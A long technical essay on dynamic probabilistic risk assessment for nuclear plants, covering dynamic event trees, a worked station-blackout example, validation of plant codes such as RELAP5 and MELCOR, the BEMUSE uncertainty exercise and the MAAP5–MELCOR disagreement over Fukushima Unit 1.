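# Validated simulators in dynamic probabilistic risk assessment, and what could play their part for AI systems

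## What a dynamic event tree takes from its simulator

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is a method for estimating the danger of a complicated system whose worst accidents are too rare to estimate it from past accidents alone. Analysts list the ways an accident could unfold, then estimate how often each would happen and how bad it would be. The method developed in the nuclear industry in the 1970s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2025) still describes it as a key tool for assessing plant safety.

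Dynamic PRA uses a computer simulation to calculate how each accident unfolds over time, so its risk estimates can be no better than the simulation. For nuclear plants, the simulators are large programs called plant codes, such as RELAP5 and MELCOR. They calculate how pressure, temperature and water level in a reactor change during an accident, and engineers have compared their results with experiments for decades. AI systems have no simulator of similar scope for estimating, say, how many times a year a software agent destroys its owner's data. How much that matters depends on what the simulator does in the calculation, which the event tree shows.

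### The conventional event tree

An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as the loss of outside electric power to a plant. The analyst lists in a row the safety functions that should respond: the reactor shuts down, the diesel generators start, a pump feeds water to the steam generators, and the crew restores power. At each function the tree forks into success and failure. Each path from the initiating event to a tip is an accident sequence with an end state, such as core damage or safe shutdown. The probability at a fork usually comes from a fault tree, a logic diagram that traces a system's failure to failures of its parts. Multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along a path gives the frequency of that sequence, and adding the frequencies of all sequences that end in core damage gives the core damage frequency.

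Sandia National Laboratories' *Dynamic Event Tree Branching* names two limitations of conventional event trees: the analyst fixes the order of events in advance, and the effects of timing do not appear explicitly. A relief valve that opens and closes repeatedly as pressure changes, for example, has no natural place in a fixed sequence of branches. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment Research*, a traditional PRA treats time only implicitly, through assumptions and success criteria. A success criterion is a rule such as "one of the two pumps, running for a day, is enough".

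Engineers often derive those rules with a plant code, so conventional PRA relies on simulators too. In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, an opinion paper for NRC staff, Siu, a former researcher in the dynamic field, stresses that ordinary event trees already use heat and flow calculations, fire growth models and repair time distributions. Dynamic PRA differs in when the simulator runs. In the conventional method, it runs before the analyst draws the tree, and its output enters the tree as a yes or a no.

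Reducing physics to a yes or a no ignores partial success. A pump that runs for half its required time counts as failed, although the heat it removed gave the crew extra hours. Siu calls these "game over" assumptions and thinks them adequate for many design decisions, but he worries that they discourage plants from planning for such partial failures. Alfonsi, Rabiti and colleagues (2013), in *RAVEN*, add that in a static tree the condition of the plant does not affect how likely the next event is. This is a serious gap when modeling people, because operators at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima throttled or switched off a safety function, and Siu attributes those actions partly to what the plant was doing at the time.

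### How the tree grows

A dynamic event tree does away with the fixed row. A simulator runs the accident forward, and the tree splits whenever the simulated plant meets a branching rule, a condition that the analyst has written down beforehand. Alfonsi and colleagues describe the procedure for RAVEN, a program from Idaho National Laboratory that steers a plant code. With the variations that other programs allow, it goes like this:

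1. The analyst starts a single simulation from the state of the plant just after the initiating event.
2. While the simulation runs, a control program compares its state with the branching rules. A threshold rule fires when a quantity such as pressure passes a set value. A demand rule fires when the simulated plant calls on a component, for instance a relief valve. A time rule fires at a set moment.
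3. When a rule fires, the program stops the run and saves the complete state to a restart file.
4. From that file it starts one new simulation for each possible outcome, with the valve stuck open in one and working in another. The new runs need not repeat the history they share.
5. Each new branch receives a probability conditional on everything before it, and the probability of the whole path is the product of these.
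6. To keep the tree manageable, some programs drop branches whose probability has fallen below a cut-off, or merge branches whose states have become nearly alike.
7. A run ends when it crosses the damage limit, settles into a safe state or reaches a maximum time. The program classifies the end state and adds up the probabilities of all paths that finish in it.

As an example of the threshold rule, suppose test data give the probability that a pipe has burst by the time the pressure reaches any given value. The analyst marks the pressures at which that probability is 10%, 20% and so on. Each time the simulated pressure reaches a mark, the run splits in two, one where the pipe bursts at that pressure and one where it holds.

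Analysts most easily go wrong at step 6. Trees grow very fast. O'Leary, Das and colleagues, in *A Visualization Technique for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2026), analysed a heated tank with three valves, each of which can stick open or stick shut. At the first moment the tree already has seven branches, one for each of the six possible failures and one for no failure. Over forty half-hour steps, even a method that only samples the tree produced about 5,500 scenarios and 82,000 nodes. It found that the tank fails with probability 5.4 × 10⁻³. When thousands of branches each carry a tiny probability, a cut-off that drops low-probability branches can discard a large share of the total before any branch reaches an outcome, so Alfonsi and colleagues do not let RAVEN's users set one. Siu warns that careless grouping of scenarios can also hide a rare catastrophe among common mishaps.

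He flags a subtler problem in step 7. Plant codes sometimes hang under numerically difficult conditions, and some developers stop the run and count it as a system failure, so the failure probability includes program failures as well as plant accidents.

RAVEN is one of several such tools. ADAPT, which Ohio State University and Sandia developed, drives dynamic event trees and lets the simulator's state trigger branching, so that forks occur only where they make physical sense. EMRALD, an open-source tool from Idaho National Laboratory, uses linked diagrams to connect component failures and operator actions to outside simulations, such as those of floods.

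### The formula and its two sources

Written out, the frequency of core damage that follows from one initiating event is

$$F=\lambda\sum_{s}\left(\prod_{k=1}^{n_s}p_{s,k}\right)I_s$$

Here $\lambda$ is the frequency of the initiating event, $s$ runs over the sequences in the tree, and $p_{s,k}$ is the probability of the branch that sequence $s$ takes at its $k$-th fork, given its history before that fork. The indicator $I_s$ is 1 if the simulated state crosses the damage limit and 0 otherwise. The usual test for core damage is the peak temperature of the cladding, the metal tube around the fuel, so $I_s=1$ when $\max_t T_s(t)\ge T_{\text{limit}}$.

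The frequency $\lambda$ comes from records of past power failures, not the simulator. The indicator comes almost entirely from the simulator, but people choose the limit. Alfonsi and colleagues cite three possible limits, a PRA success criterion of about 1,255 kelvin, a US regulatory limit of about 1,478 and a material transition temperature of about 1,700, and they treat the true failure temperature as uncertain across that range.

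Dynamic event trees can combine constant branch probabilities with ones that depend on time. *Development of a Station Blackout Benchmark Case Study for Dynamic Probabilistic Risk* (O'Leary, Nassar and colleagues, July 2026) divides its plant into a PRA model, which holds the failure data, and a physics model in the plant code RELAP5-3D. Some of the probabilities are constants from industry records. For example, the steam-driven feedwater pump fails to start automatically with probability 3.79 × 10⁻³, whatever the plant's condition. For the batteries, the PRA model holds a distribution over time, with exhaustion possible between two and eight hours and most likely at six.

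Other probabilities cannot be calculated without a simulated quantity. If the automatic start fails, the crew must start the pump by hand. When the water level nears the top of the fuel, the benchmark increases the stress multiplier from 2 to 5, which raises the probability that they omit this step. Heat and pressure also weaken metal by slowly stretching it, which is known as creep. For the pipe that joins the pressuriser to the coolant loop, the benchmark adds up the damage from the entire simulated history of pressure and temperature into one number $R$. The probability of rupture is $\Phi(\ln R/0.4)$, where $\Phi$ is the normal cumulative distribution. This probability is 50% at $R=1$ and about 4% at $R=0.5$, so a modest error in the simulated history can change it substantially.

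The simulator also determines which forks exist and, through its simulated clock, their order. In the benchmark, the seals of the main coolant pumps can start to leak faster only once the coolant reaches its boiling point, so a sequence whose coolant never reaches it has no such fork.

None of this covers mechanisms that nobody put into the model. Siu recalls a plant where a worker stepped on a gas line to reach something higher up and broke the line, causing an explosion and a fire. A structural model could represent the load of a foot on a pipe, but only if someone had thought to include both. A sum over sequences contains only those that the simulator and the branching rules can together produce, and Siu concludes that a model that omits important mechanisms will underestimate the risk.

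### A small station blackout, with invented numbers

A station blackout is the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant, from both the grid and the emergency generators. Batteries then power the instruments and some controls, and a pump driven by the reactor's own steam can keep removing heat while the batteries last. All numbers in the following toy case are invented.

A blackout occurs with frequency $\lambda = 2\times10^{-5}$ per year. The pump works until the batteries are empty. A time rule splits the tree at four hours, when the batteries fail with probability 0.2. If they survive, the tree splits again at six hours, when they fail with probability 0.625; otherwise they fail at eight hours. Once the pump stops, the simulator calculates how long the remaining water takes to boil down to the top of the fuel, a point called core uncovery. It takes 2 hours after the earliest battery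 failure, 2.5 after the middle one and 3 after the latest, because the fuel gives off less heat as time passes. A second branching rule splits the tree at core uncovery according to whether the crew has restored power. Based on data from past outages, the chance that power is still off after $t$ hours is $e^{-t/5}$. If power is back, the emergency pumps refill the reactor and the sequence ends safely. If it is not, the simulation continues until the cladding passes its limit.

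| Batteries empty at | Probability | Core uncovery (simulator) | Power still off (outage data) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 0.20 | 6.0 hours | 0.30 | 0.060 |
| 6 hours | 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.50 | 8.5 hours | 0.18 | 0.090 |
| 8 hours | 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.30 | 11.0 hours | 0.11 | 0.033 |

The products add up to 0.183. The three sequences in which power returns in time have $I_s=0$, so they add nothing to this total. Multiplying the sum by $\lambda$ gives a core damage frequency of about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about once in 270,000 years of operation.

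Only the third column comes from the simulator, but the fourth depends on it, because the analyst needs a time from the simulator to look up the outage data. Siu writes $P(T_R>T_A)$ for the probability that the time required for recovery, $T_R$, exceeds the time available, $T_A$. Repair records give some information about $T_R$, but in an accident that has never happened at the plant, $T_A$ can only be calculated.

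A conventional tree could handle the same case with one cautious assumption, a battery life of four hours and hence a deadline of six. It would give 6 × 10⁻⁶, more than 1.5 times the dynamic result. Assuming a six-hour battery life instead would give 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, practically the dynamic result. So the dynamic tree is worth the effort here only if nobody could have known beforehand which fixed assumption was right. In practice, analysts reduce this problem by using several time windows; Siu's example of a conventional blackout tree has four. The windows still leave out continuous variation, such as how much water is in the storage tank or when the crew sheds electrical load to spare the batteries. They also poorly handle competition for staff, which figured prominently at Fukushima.

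Alfonsi and colleagues' demonstration has the same structure. Repair teams work on diesel generators, a switchyard and a grid line while the core heats up, until either power returns or the cladding fails. The tree grew to 593 branches, which formed 290 complete histories. Most of these fell close to the boundary between failure and success, whereas plain random sampling would have spread them evenly. The demonstration met its aim of showing that the branching machinery worked, but it provides very little evidence about a real reactor. The team compressed the accident into 2,500 seconds to get a reasonable number of failures, and they ran the plant code RELAP-7 without its model of mixed water and steam, so the simulated coolant could not boil.

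### Dynamic PRA without a plant code

According to Siu, dynamic PRA now covers any approach that simulates how a system behaves and how accidents develop over time, whether or not it models the physical forces involved. Many people in the field take the term more narrowly, to mean a huge calculation with a plant code at its centre. When the physics can be left out, a simple object-oriented simulation is enough, with each generator, battery and repair crew represented as an object with its own state and clock.

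His example is a model of power recovery at a plant with two emergency diesel generators. It follows the draining of the batteries, the random failure of the generators, and the simultaneous repair of the generators and the grid. A battery begins to drain only when its generator has failed. An engineer who knew the plant's electrical system but had little experience of simulation built the model without much difficulty. Parhizkar (2022), in *Simulation-based Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, surveys a range of such methods, many of them from outside nuclear power. Markov models, which track the probability of moving between a limited set of states, have been applied to autonomous vehicles and hospital software. GoldSim, a general-purpose program, has been used to model spacecraft thrusters and is also suited to mines and watersheds.

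PyCATSHOO, a tool from the French utility EDF, falls between these and the plant codes. It handles processes that a limited set of equations can describe, and EDF has applied it to early design work on a sodium-cooled reactor whose relevant physics the developers consider fairly simple. Siu thinks a more complex tool is necessary for anything that demands a full calculation of heat and flow. He also describes an early study in which the physics was too crude. It joined a highly simplified plant model to a model of the operating crew, and in some situations the simulated plant did not match the crew's procedures, which were based on more realistic calculations.

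Dynamic PRA therefore does not always need a plant code, but it always needs a model of whatever its branching rules and end states refer to. In the toy blackout, a few lines of arithmetic would be enough to model the batteries, but the analyst still needs a source for the time to core uncovery. If the analyst types in "2 hours" and that number came from a plant code, the analysis still depends on the code.

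### Use and validation

In the same paper, a draft that appears from its references to date from about 2019, Siu wrote that, to his knowledge, the tools under development were not supporting decisions about US plants. He noted some marginal exceptions. Calculations of how a release spreads beyond the site are a form of dynamic PRA, as are, in his view, long-term assessments of waste repositories. A few designers of advanced reactors also seem to have used dynamic methods since the early 1980s.

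*Methods and Feature Enhancements for Industry Use of EMRALD* (Pandit, Prescott and colleagues, 2023) has since reported three industrial partners and several studies on plant security, in which EMRALD links simulated attacks to calculations of reactor cooling. The aim is to find out whether a plant could replace guard posts with other measures without losing protection. Analysts also use dynamic and classical PRA together, and according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Dynamic Classical PRA* (2022), the results of one often serve as a parameter in the other. Pandit and colleagues tried to couple the two more tightly but dropped the attempt because the mathematics held only for limited scenarios.

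Dynamic PRA, however, has hardly become routine in regulatory decisions. In November 2023 the NRC hosted a workshop on using it for such decisions on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), an intergovernmental body. The NEA's announcement, *International Workshop on Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assessment*, described the published case studies as mainly research-oriented. Dang, Roewekamp and Bareith (2026), in *OECD/NEA Working Group on Risk Assessment (WGRISK)*, count at least eight methods or tools with published applications. They also find that plant owners and reviewers are put off by not knowing what criteria a review would apply or how long it would take. They list a trial review of one decision based on dynamic PRA as a longer-term recommendation. Their overview covers many countries and does not single out US decisions, but because no such trial review has yet taken place, Siu's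 remark appears to stand in substance.

Engineers distinguish verification, which establishes that a program solves the equations it is meant to solve, from validation, which compares the program's predictions with measurements for a stated use. In practice, people use the terms more loosely. Pandit and colleagues describe a validation framework for EMRALD that compares its output with SAPHIRE, a standard program for conventional PRA, and with Markov models of textbook cases, such as two identical components with a single repairer. Those comparisons use no measurements, so under the stricter definitions they are verification.

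Siu concedes that nobody has validated dynamic PRA tools in the traditional sense, and adds that the same is true of conventional PRA, since most of the accidents it models have never happened. Researchers have gathered a little evidence on the human side by comparing a simulated control-room crew with data from an empirical study of operators in a limited set of scenarios. For the rest, he suggests that reviewers judge these tools as they already judge the codes that calculate heat and flow, using the available evidence to decide whether a tool is acceptable for a specified application rather than valid in general. For heat and flow codes, that evidence includes decades of experiments.

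## How reactor codes earned trust, and how far it reaches

The accidents a plant code is meant to calculate are rare, and reactors have few of the instruments needed for a proper comparison. Engineers therefore check the code against smaller experiments and argue that the result carries over to a full-size plant. According to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *BEMUSE Phase III Report* (2007), this argument works only if the experiments at least show the phenomena expected in the plant and the code reproduces the data both qualitatively and quantitatively.

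### From conservation laws to a small reactor

A plant code divides the reactor into volumes joined by flow paths and tracks how much water, steam and energy each volume holds. The accounting follows from the established laws of conservation of mass, energy and momentum. The errors come from simplification. Glaeser, D'Auria and colleagues (2011), in *Main Results of the OECD Best Estimate Methods, Uncertainty and Sensitivity Evaluation*, point out that the codes average over a pipe's cross-section, although the speed of real water varies across it, and leave out some of the interactions between steam and liquid. Developers fill such gaps with correlations, which are formulas fitted to measurements.

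A simplified heat balance for a piece of the reactor core shows where the correlations enter:

$$C\frac{dT}{dt}=P_{\text{decay}}+P_{\text{ox}}-hA\,(T-T_f)$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the piece and $T$ its temperature. $P_{\text{decay}}$ is the heat from radioactive decay, $P_{\text{ox}}$ the heat released when hot cladding reacts with steam, $A$ the surface area in contact with the coolant and $T_f$ the coolant's temperature. The equation only adds up heat gained and lost. The hard part is finding $h$, the heat transfer coefficient, which falls steeply when a wet fuel rod dries out. No one can derive it from the conservation laws at the coarse resolution of a plant code, so it has to come from experiments.

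Separate-effects tests supply $h$ and many similar quantities. Each isolates one phenomenon, such as the drying out of a heated tube or the rate at which water and steam escape through a broken pipe. They don't show whether the fitted formulas still work when all the phenomena occur together. Integral tests address that by running a whole accident in a scaled-down plant. Most such facilities use electric heaters in place of nuclear fuel. The Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT) in Idaho was the only one where engineers ran safety experiments with a nuclear core.

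This testing has been extensive. *International Code Assessment and Applications Program* (Schultz, 1993) summarised 62 assessments by members of an international programme, 58 of them on two versions of RELAP5. For the older version, ten assessments covered separate effects and 38 covered integral behaviour. Of those 38, 18 used LOFT and eight used records from working power stations, including a steam generator tube rupture at the Doel 2 plant in Belgium. The programme also listed the faults it found. For example, poor modelling of the friction between steam and water affected calculations of large breaks, small breaks and ordinary operating upsets. Such lists help make a code usable, because an analyst who knows where it goes wrong can allow for the error.

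Applying a code tested on small rigs to a full-size reactor can still go wrong. When a large pipe breaks, emergency cooling water flows down a narrow ring-shaped gap inside the reactor vessel and meets steam rushing the other way, which sweeps some of the water out through the break before it reaches the bottom. *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins* (Boyack, Duffey and colleagues, 1988) describes a check of how well the plant code TRAC predicts this, using data from rigs at one-fifteenth, two-fifteenths and one-fifth of full size and from one full-size rig. The code overpredicted the amount of water reaching the bottom of the vessel at the smaller scales and underpredicted it at full scale. Correcting a reactor prediction by the error measured only on the small rigs would therefore have moved it in the wrong direction.

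### Fourteen steps to an uncertainty figure

Until 1988, US rules dealt with the remaining error by deliberate pessimism. A plant's owner had to assume, for instance, that the fuel gave off 1.2 times the standard decay heat. In one early study, removing a selection of these assumptions lowered the calculated peak cladding temperature by about 390 kelvin. In August 1988 the NRC approved a revised rule that allowed realistic calculations, known as best-estimate calculations, provided that the owner quantified their uncertainty and included it in the comparison with the limit. To show that this was possible, the NRC and its contractors developed the Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty method (CSAU). Boyack and colleagues set out its fourteen steps:

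1. Specify the accident scenario.
2. Choose the plant.
3. List the physical processes that occur in the scenario and rank them by their effect on the safety criterion.
4. Freeze the version of the code, so that later changes cannot affect the conclusions.
5. Collect the documentation, including the source, data and accuracy of each correlation.
6. Compare what the scenario requires with what the code can calculate.
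7. Select separate-effects and integral tests that cover the highly ranked processes.
8. Decide how finely to divide the plant into volumes, and use the same division when simulating the tests.
9. Simulate the tests and express the differences from the data as a bias and a spread.
10. Determine how those differences change with scale.
11. Estimate the effect of not knowing the exact state of the reactor, such as the condition of its fuel, when the accident begins.
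12. Run the plant calculation repeatedly, varying each contributor to the uncertainty.
13. Combine the results and add any separate biases.
14. State the total uncertainty, for example as a temperature that the cladding has a 95% probability of staying below.

Step 3 keeps the analysis manageable, because nobody can quantify the uncertainty of every process in a reactor. Experts rank the processes in a phenomena identification and ranking table. Much depends on their judgement, since a process that they rank low or fail to list receives little further scrutiny.

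Boyack and colleagues' demonstration concerned a large break in a pipe that returns cooled water to the vessel of a four-loop Westinghouse reactor. The experts identified six groups of processes, including flow through the break, heat stored in the fuel and the sweeping-out of emergency water. From 184 temperatures calculated by TRAC, the team built response surfaces, simple formulas that imitate the code's output, and sampled them 50,000 times. For the first temperature peak, which follows the break almost immediately, the 95th percentile was 1,059 kelvin.

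They still had to add biases for effects that the sampling did not cover. The largest came from defects in TRAC itself. For the last of the three peaks, when water refills the core, the team added 89 kelvin because TRAC's implementation of a heat transfer correlation underestimated temperatures. They added another 59 because the code did not adequately model how steam carries water out of the core. These and three smaller corrections raised the 95% value for that peak from 997 to 1,129 kelvin, making it the highest of the three. The regulatory limit is about 1,478 kelvin, so even a considerable error in the uncertainty estimate would not have changed the conclusion that this plant would stay below the limit in this accident.

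The NRC later generalised the approach in Regulatory Guide 1.203, which advises developers on how to build and assess models of transients and accidents. The NRC's *Regulatory Guide* (2006) announced it in the Federal Register. CSAU had grown out of one rule on emergency cooling and one worked example, whereas the guide covers many kinds of accident within the plant's design basis, meaning the accidents that its designers must show it can withstand. Core melts are outside the design basis. Models that were already approved did not need revision, but a licensee who proposed to use an unapproved one could expect a review. Under the NRC's companion instructions, reviewers verify that the model is adequate for the accident under consideration. They examine either the estimate of uncertainty or, under the older rules, the proof that the results err on the safe side.

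### Lewis's objection

In January 1989 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that advises the NRC, endorsed CSAU and agreed that its general approach could also be used in research on severe accidents, in which the core is badly damaged. The committee's letter, *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology for Determination of Uncertainty* (1989), ends with a dissenting note by one member, Harold Lewis. He did not object to the work but thought the committee gave it too much credit.

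Lewis argued that "sensitivity is not uncertainty". Varying an input shows how far the output moves, but this reveals the output's uncertainty only if the analyst already knows how uncertain the input is. He also argued that comparing a code with experimental data would tell us something about its errors if developers did not improve the code during the comparisons. In his word, the codes are "matured", so they fit the tests, but their error in any other circumstances is unknown. He wanted to know the chance that the real temperature would be 100 degrees Fahrenheit (about 56 kelvin) above the predicted one.

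The CSAU team could partly answer the first point, because steps 9 and 10 derive some of the input ranges from test data. But within each range they treated every value as equally likely, because they found no reason in the literature to prefer any particular distribution. So the 95% in their result rests partly on an assumption about inputs, as Lewis said.

The second point is harder to answer. Freezing the code prevents developers from adjusting it during the assessment, but does not undo earlier adjustments. The full-size cooling-water tests are better evidence, since they exposed an error that the small-scale data would have misrepresented. Boyack and colleagues also conceded much of the point, treating agreement with integral tests as supporting evidence only, because a code's accuracy on a small facility does not transfer directly to a full-size plant.

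Later statistical methods made the first problem easier to overlook. The German safety organisation GRS popularised an approach in which the analyst assigns a distribution to each uncertain input, then draws all the inputs at random for each run of the code. The number of runs comes from a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the 95th percentile of all possible outputs. The chance that the highest of $n$ runs lies above that percentile is therefore $1-0.95^n$, which reaches 95% at $n=59$. Fifty-nine runs are enough however many inputs are uncertain, so the method needs much less computation than building response surfaces for dozens of them.

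The guarantee applies to the distribution of the code's outputs, not to the temperature in a reactor. If the analyst has set the input ranges too narrow, or if the code lacks an important process, all 59 runs can be wrong together. The University of Pisa developed a method that avoids input ranges by taking the differences between code and experiment across many tests and extrapolating them to the plant. This comes closer to what Lewis asked for, but it needs a large collection of relevant tests. It also cannot identify the source of an error, and according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency no theory supports the extrapolation.

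### BEMUSE: many teams, one experiment

An international exercise called BEMUSE, which ran in six phases from January 2004 to September 2010, later gave some idea of how well such methods work in practice. Participants described their methods in the first phase, recalculated a LOFT experiment known as L2-5 in the second, and put uncertainty bands on the results in the third. They repeated the work for a full-size power plant in the fourth and fifth phases and drew conclusions in the sixth. Fourteen teams from ten countries took part in at least one phase, using RELAP5, TRACE, ATHLET, CATHARE, MARS and the Russian code TECH-M-97. Most teams used the Wilks approach, and Pisa used its own.

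LOFT was a 50-megawatt reactor with 1,300 fuel rods. In the L2-5 test, the operators opened valves to imitate a complete break in one of the large coolant pipes. The reactor shut down after a quarter of a second, and the operators switched off the pumps within a second. They had disconnected the pumps' flywheels so that the flow would stop unusually fast. The cladding temperature peaked at 1,078 ± 13 kelvin after 28 seconds, and water had cooled the whole core again by 65 seconds.

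The organisers could compare bands from ten teams for this test. The participants had agreed to give a lower limit at the 5th percentile and an upper limit at the 95th, each with 95% confidence. On the temperature measures, eight teams' bands contained the data. Of the other two teams, one set its lower limit too high for the first temperature peak, and the other set its upper limit too low for the second. Setting the upper limit too low is the dangerous error, because a regulator compares that limit with the legal maximum.

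A band several hundred kelvin wide can easily enclose the measurement, so eight successes out of ten are weak evidence of skill. The bands ranged in width from 138 to 471 kelvin on the first peak and from 127 to 599 on the second. Their upper limits differed by up to 150 kelvin on the first peak and up to 200 on the second, well over twice the 56-kelvin error Lewis had asked about, even though the teams were analysing the same experiment.

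The teams also predicted when the accumulators, tanks that inject water automatically once the pressure has fallen far enough, would begin injecting. Injection actually began 16.8 seconds into the test. Four of the ten teams gave upper limits that were too early, and a fifth team's upper limit coincided with the measurement. All the misses were in the same direction, which looks more like a shared error than bad luck. The Pisa team's band enclosed the measurement but was 15.5 seconds wide, nearly as long as the time to injection.

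BEMUSE did not answer Lewis's second objection, because L2-5 was not a blind test. An international exercise had used the experiment more than twenty years earlier, and Schultz's collection includes two assessments of RELAP5 against it, so the participants could look up the measured result. Still, two teams' bands missed the measurement, so evidently not every team had widened its bands until the measurement fell inside.

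The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency also cautioned against applying the results to a power plant. The LOFT core was only 1.7 metres tall and cooled down in about a minute, compared with 200 to 450 seconds for a typical plant. The second half of BEMUSE therefore turned to Zion, a 3,250-megawatt pressurised-water plant near Chicago that had closed in 1998. No such pipe break ever happened there, so the exercise could only compare the teams' results with one another.

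The organisers tried to reduce the disagreement seen on LOFT. They supplied the plant's geometry, fixed the pump speeds and the pressure in the containment (the building around the reactor) over time, and drew up a common list of uncertain inputs and their ranges. The teams' central estimates of the peak cladding temperature still ran from 1,185 to 1,326 kelvin, and their uncertainty bands all overlapped only between 1,221 and 1,238 kelvin. Glaeser and colleagues note that three teams had used only the common inputs and ignored the uncertainty in the code's own models. Reventos, Glaeser and colleagues (2011), in *Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis for a Nuclear Power Plant*, trace much of the spread to how each team modelled the vessel and the fuel, and to how closely it followed the recommended procedures.

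So the result depends on both the code and its user. In this exercise, two teams with the same program could divide the vessel differently and get different temperatures. Glaeser and colleagues judge the methods mature enough for licensing, but they stress the importance of the user's skill and experience. Their judgment seems fair as long as the calculated temperature stays well below the limit, as it did in the CSAU demonstration. A disagreement of 141 kelvin would matter a lot in a plant with a margin of only 100 kelvin.

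The best reply to Lewis's second point is a blind prediction, which the analyst makes before seeing the measured result. Nuclear organisations have long arranged such tests. In international standard problems, many teams calculate the same experiment, and the organisers sometimes withhold the data until the teams have submitted their results. A blind test rules out tuning to that particular experiment, but it cannot rule out an error that appears only at full scale. Lewis's question about "other circumstances" then becomes a question of how much the reactor differs from the tests.

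### After the core melts

The codes described so far mostly deal with a core that keeps its shape. Once the fuel melts and collapses, analysts use severe-accident codes such as MELCOR, which Sandia National Laboratories develops for the NRC, and MAAP, which belongs to the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the US power industry's research body. MELCOR has a long record of tests, which Sandia's *Verification and Validation* page groups by subject. The following table gives a selection.

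| What the tests examine | Examples |
|---|---|
| Coolant flow and heat in the vessel and its pipes | Marviken blowdown tests, FLECHT SEASET, NEPTUN |
| Heating and break-up of the core | CORA-13, Quench-11, LOFT FP-2 |
| Release of radioactive material from fuel | VERCORS, VI tests at Oak Ridge |
| Movement of radioactive particles | LACE, ABCOVE, DEMONA |
| Pressure, hydrogen and steam in the containment | HDR, NUPEC M-7-1 |
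| Molten debris outside the vessel | OECD-MCCI, SURC |
| Whole accidents, or tests that combine several stages | Phébus FPT1 and FPT3, Three Mile Island 2, Fukushima |

Kmetyk (1994), in *Survey of MELCOR Assessment and Selected Applications*, found that some of the phenomena modeled in MELCOR had not been assessed at all and that no experiment contained every feature of a severe accident. Three Mile Island was the only case at full plant scale, and it also lacked some features. She concluded that plant calculations also needed to be checked through expert opinion on whether they were reasonable, sensitivity studies, and comparison with other codes. Fukushima has since added three more core melts, but measurements were sparse during the decisive first ten hours at Unit 1.

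MELCOR did well in some of the individual tests, though at times only after adjustments. Kmetyk's *MELCOR Assessment at SNL* compared the code with a natural circulation experiment, in which water moves around the cooling system without pumps. With liquid water alone, MELCOR calculated a core flow of 1.41 kilograms per second against a measured 1.47, a difference within the measurement error. With steam in the circuit, the standard model failed. After Kmetyk divided the steam generator tubes into stacks of smaller volumes and changed several other settings, the code reproduced the pattern but still overestimated the flow by about 30%. These changes are a small example of what Lewis meant by maturing, because she knew the measured flow when she made them.

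Kmetyk's comparison of MELCOR with the LOFT FP-2 test, which ended with partly melted fuel, bears on a later dispute. MELCOR predicted how the core heated up very well until the cladding began to react rapidly with steam. Examination of the fuel later showed that melted and refrozen material had blocked 79 to 86% of the space between the rods. MELCOR had no model of such blockages at the time. When Kmetyk imposed a blockage by hand, the calculated temperatures agreed better with the data.

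### MAAP5 and MELCOR on Fukushima Unit 1

The dispute became visible when analysts tried to work out where the melted fuel at Fukushima had gone. They used a program that calculates how debris spreads across a concrete floor, with starting conditions from MAAP5 and MELCOR simulations of Unit 1. In MAAP5, nearly the whole core poured out of the vessel as superheated liquid in about 5 seconds, while in MELCOR the release took more than an hour (4,030 seconds) and 56% of the debris was solid. The difference matters for safety because hot liquid that spreads quickly may melt through the containment's steel liner, whereas the thicker mixture would spread very slowly.

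EPRI and the US Department of Energy then sponsored a comparison of the two codes. EPRI's *Modular Accident Analysis Program (MAAP)* (2014) presents the first phase, which covered a stylised version of the Unit 1 accident up to the breach of the vessel. The codes agreed fairly well at the start and then diverged.

| Event or quantity | MAAP5 | MELCOR |
|---|---|---|
| Water falls to the top of the fuel | 3.2 hours | 2.7 hours |
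| Hydrogen generation begins | 3.7 hours | 3.6 hours |
| Plate under the core first fails | 8.8 hours | 5.1 hours |
| Outermost ring of fuel collapses | 5.9 hours | does not collapse |
| Vessel breaches | 12.6 hours | 14.5 hours |
| Space left open for steam in the damaged core | below about 10% | above about 60% |
| Steam temperature at the top of the vessel | never above 1,000 kelvin | about 1,100 kelvin |

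Before the fuel loses its shape, both codes mostly calculate how long a known amount of decay heat takes to boil away a known amount of water. The half-hour difference in the first row comes from slightly different amounts of water in the core at the start. The divergence begins when the fuel collapses into rubble, and it comes from the term $A$ in the heat balance, the surface area from which the core can lose heat.

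MAAP5 lets molten material run into the gaps in the rubble, which reduces the surface area. Once the open space falls below about a tenth, the code treats the channel as blocked, so heat stays in the debris and melts it. MELCOR represents the rubble as spheres of fixed diameter, one centimetre across in the core and two millimetres below it. More debris means more spheres and more surface, so steam keeps flowing through, carrying heat away and reacting with hot metal. MELCOR calculated about 400 kilograms more hydrogen inside the vessel than MAAP5 and, for a while, a containment pressure about 100 kilopascals higher.

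Each assumption has some support. MELCOR's developers wanted to account for uneven melting in a real core, which probably leaves some paths open for steam. The LOFT FP-2 examination is evidence for substantial blockage, but it concerned one small bundle from a different type of reactor and cannot settle what happens in a core like Unit 1's. Developers had tested both codes against similar melting experiments, but the codes diverged when they extrapolated from those experiments to a full-size reactor. The emergency-water tests had already shown that this kind of extrapolation is risky.

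The choice of code also affects which branches appear in the risk calculation. MELCOR predicts steam hot enough to burst a main steam line or jam a relief valve open, either of which would relieve the pressure before the vessel fails. MAAP5 predicts neither event. A dynamic event tree with a branching rule for steam line rupture would therefore include that branch when built with MELCOR but not with MAAP5, however carefully the analyst estimated the probabilities. The choice matters much less for total hydrogen late in an accident, after the vessel has failed, because earlier studies had found that the two codes give similar amounts.

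### The simulated crew

Operator behaviour is the part of an accident simulation with the weakest evidence. ADS-IDAC, developed at the University of Maryland, joins a plant model to a model of a control-room crew that gathers information, makes decisions and acts. Siu's comparison of a simulated crew with data, described above, refers to work of this type. The data came from a study at the Halden research centre in Norway, where real operating crews worked through accidents in a control-room simulator. Researchers compared the crews' performance with the predictions of various human reliability analysis methods.

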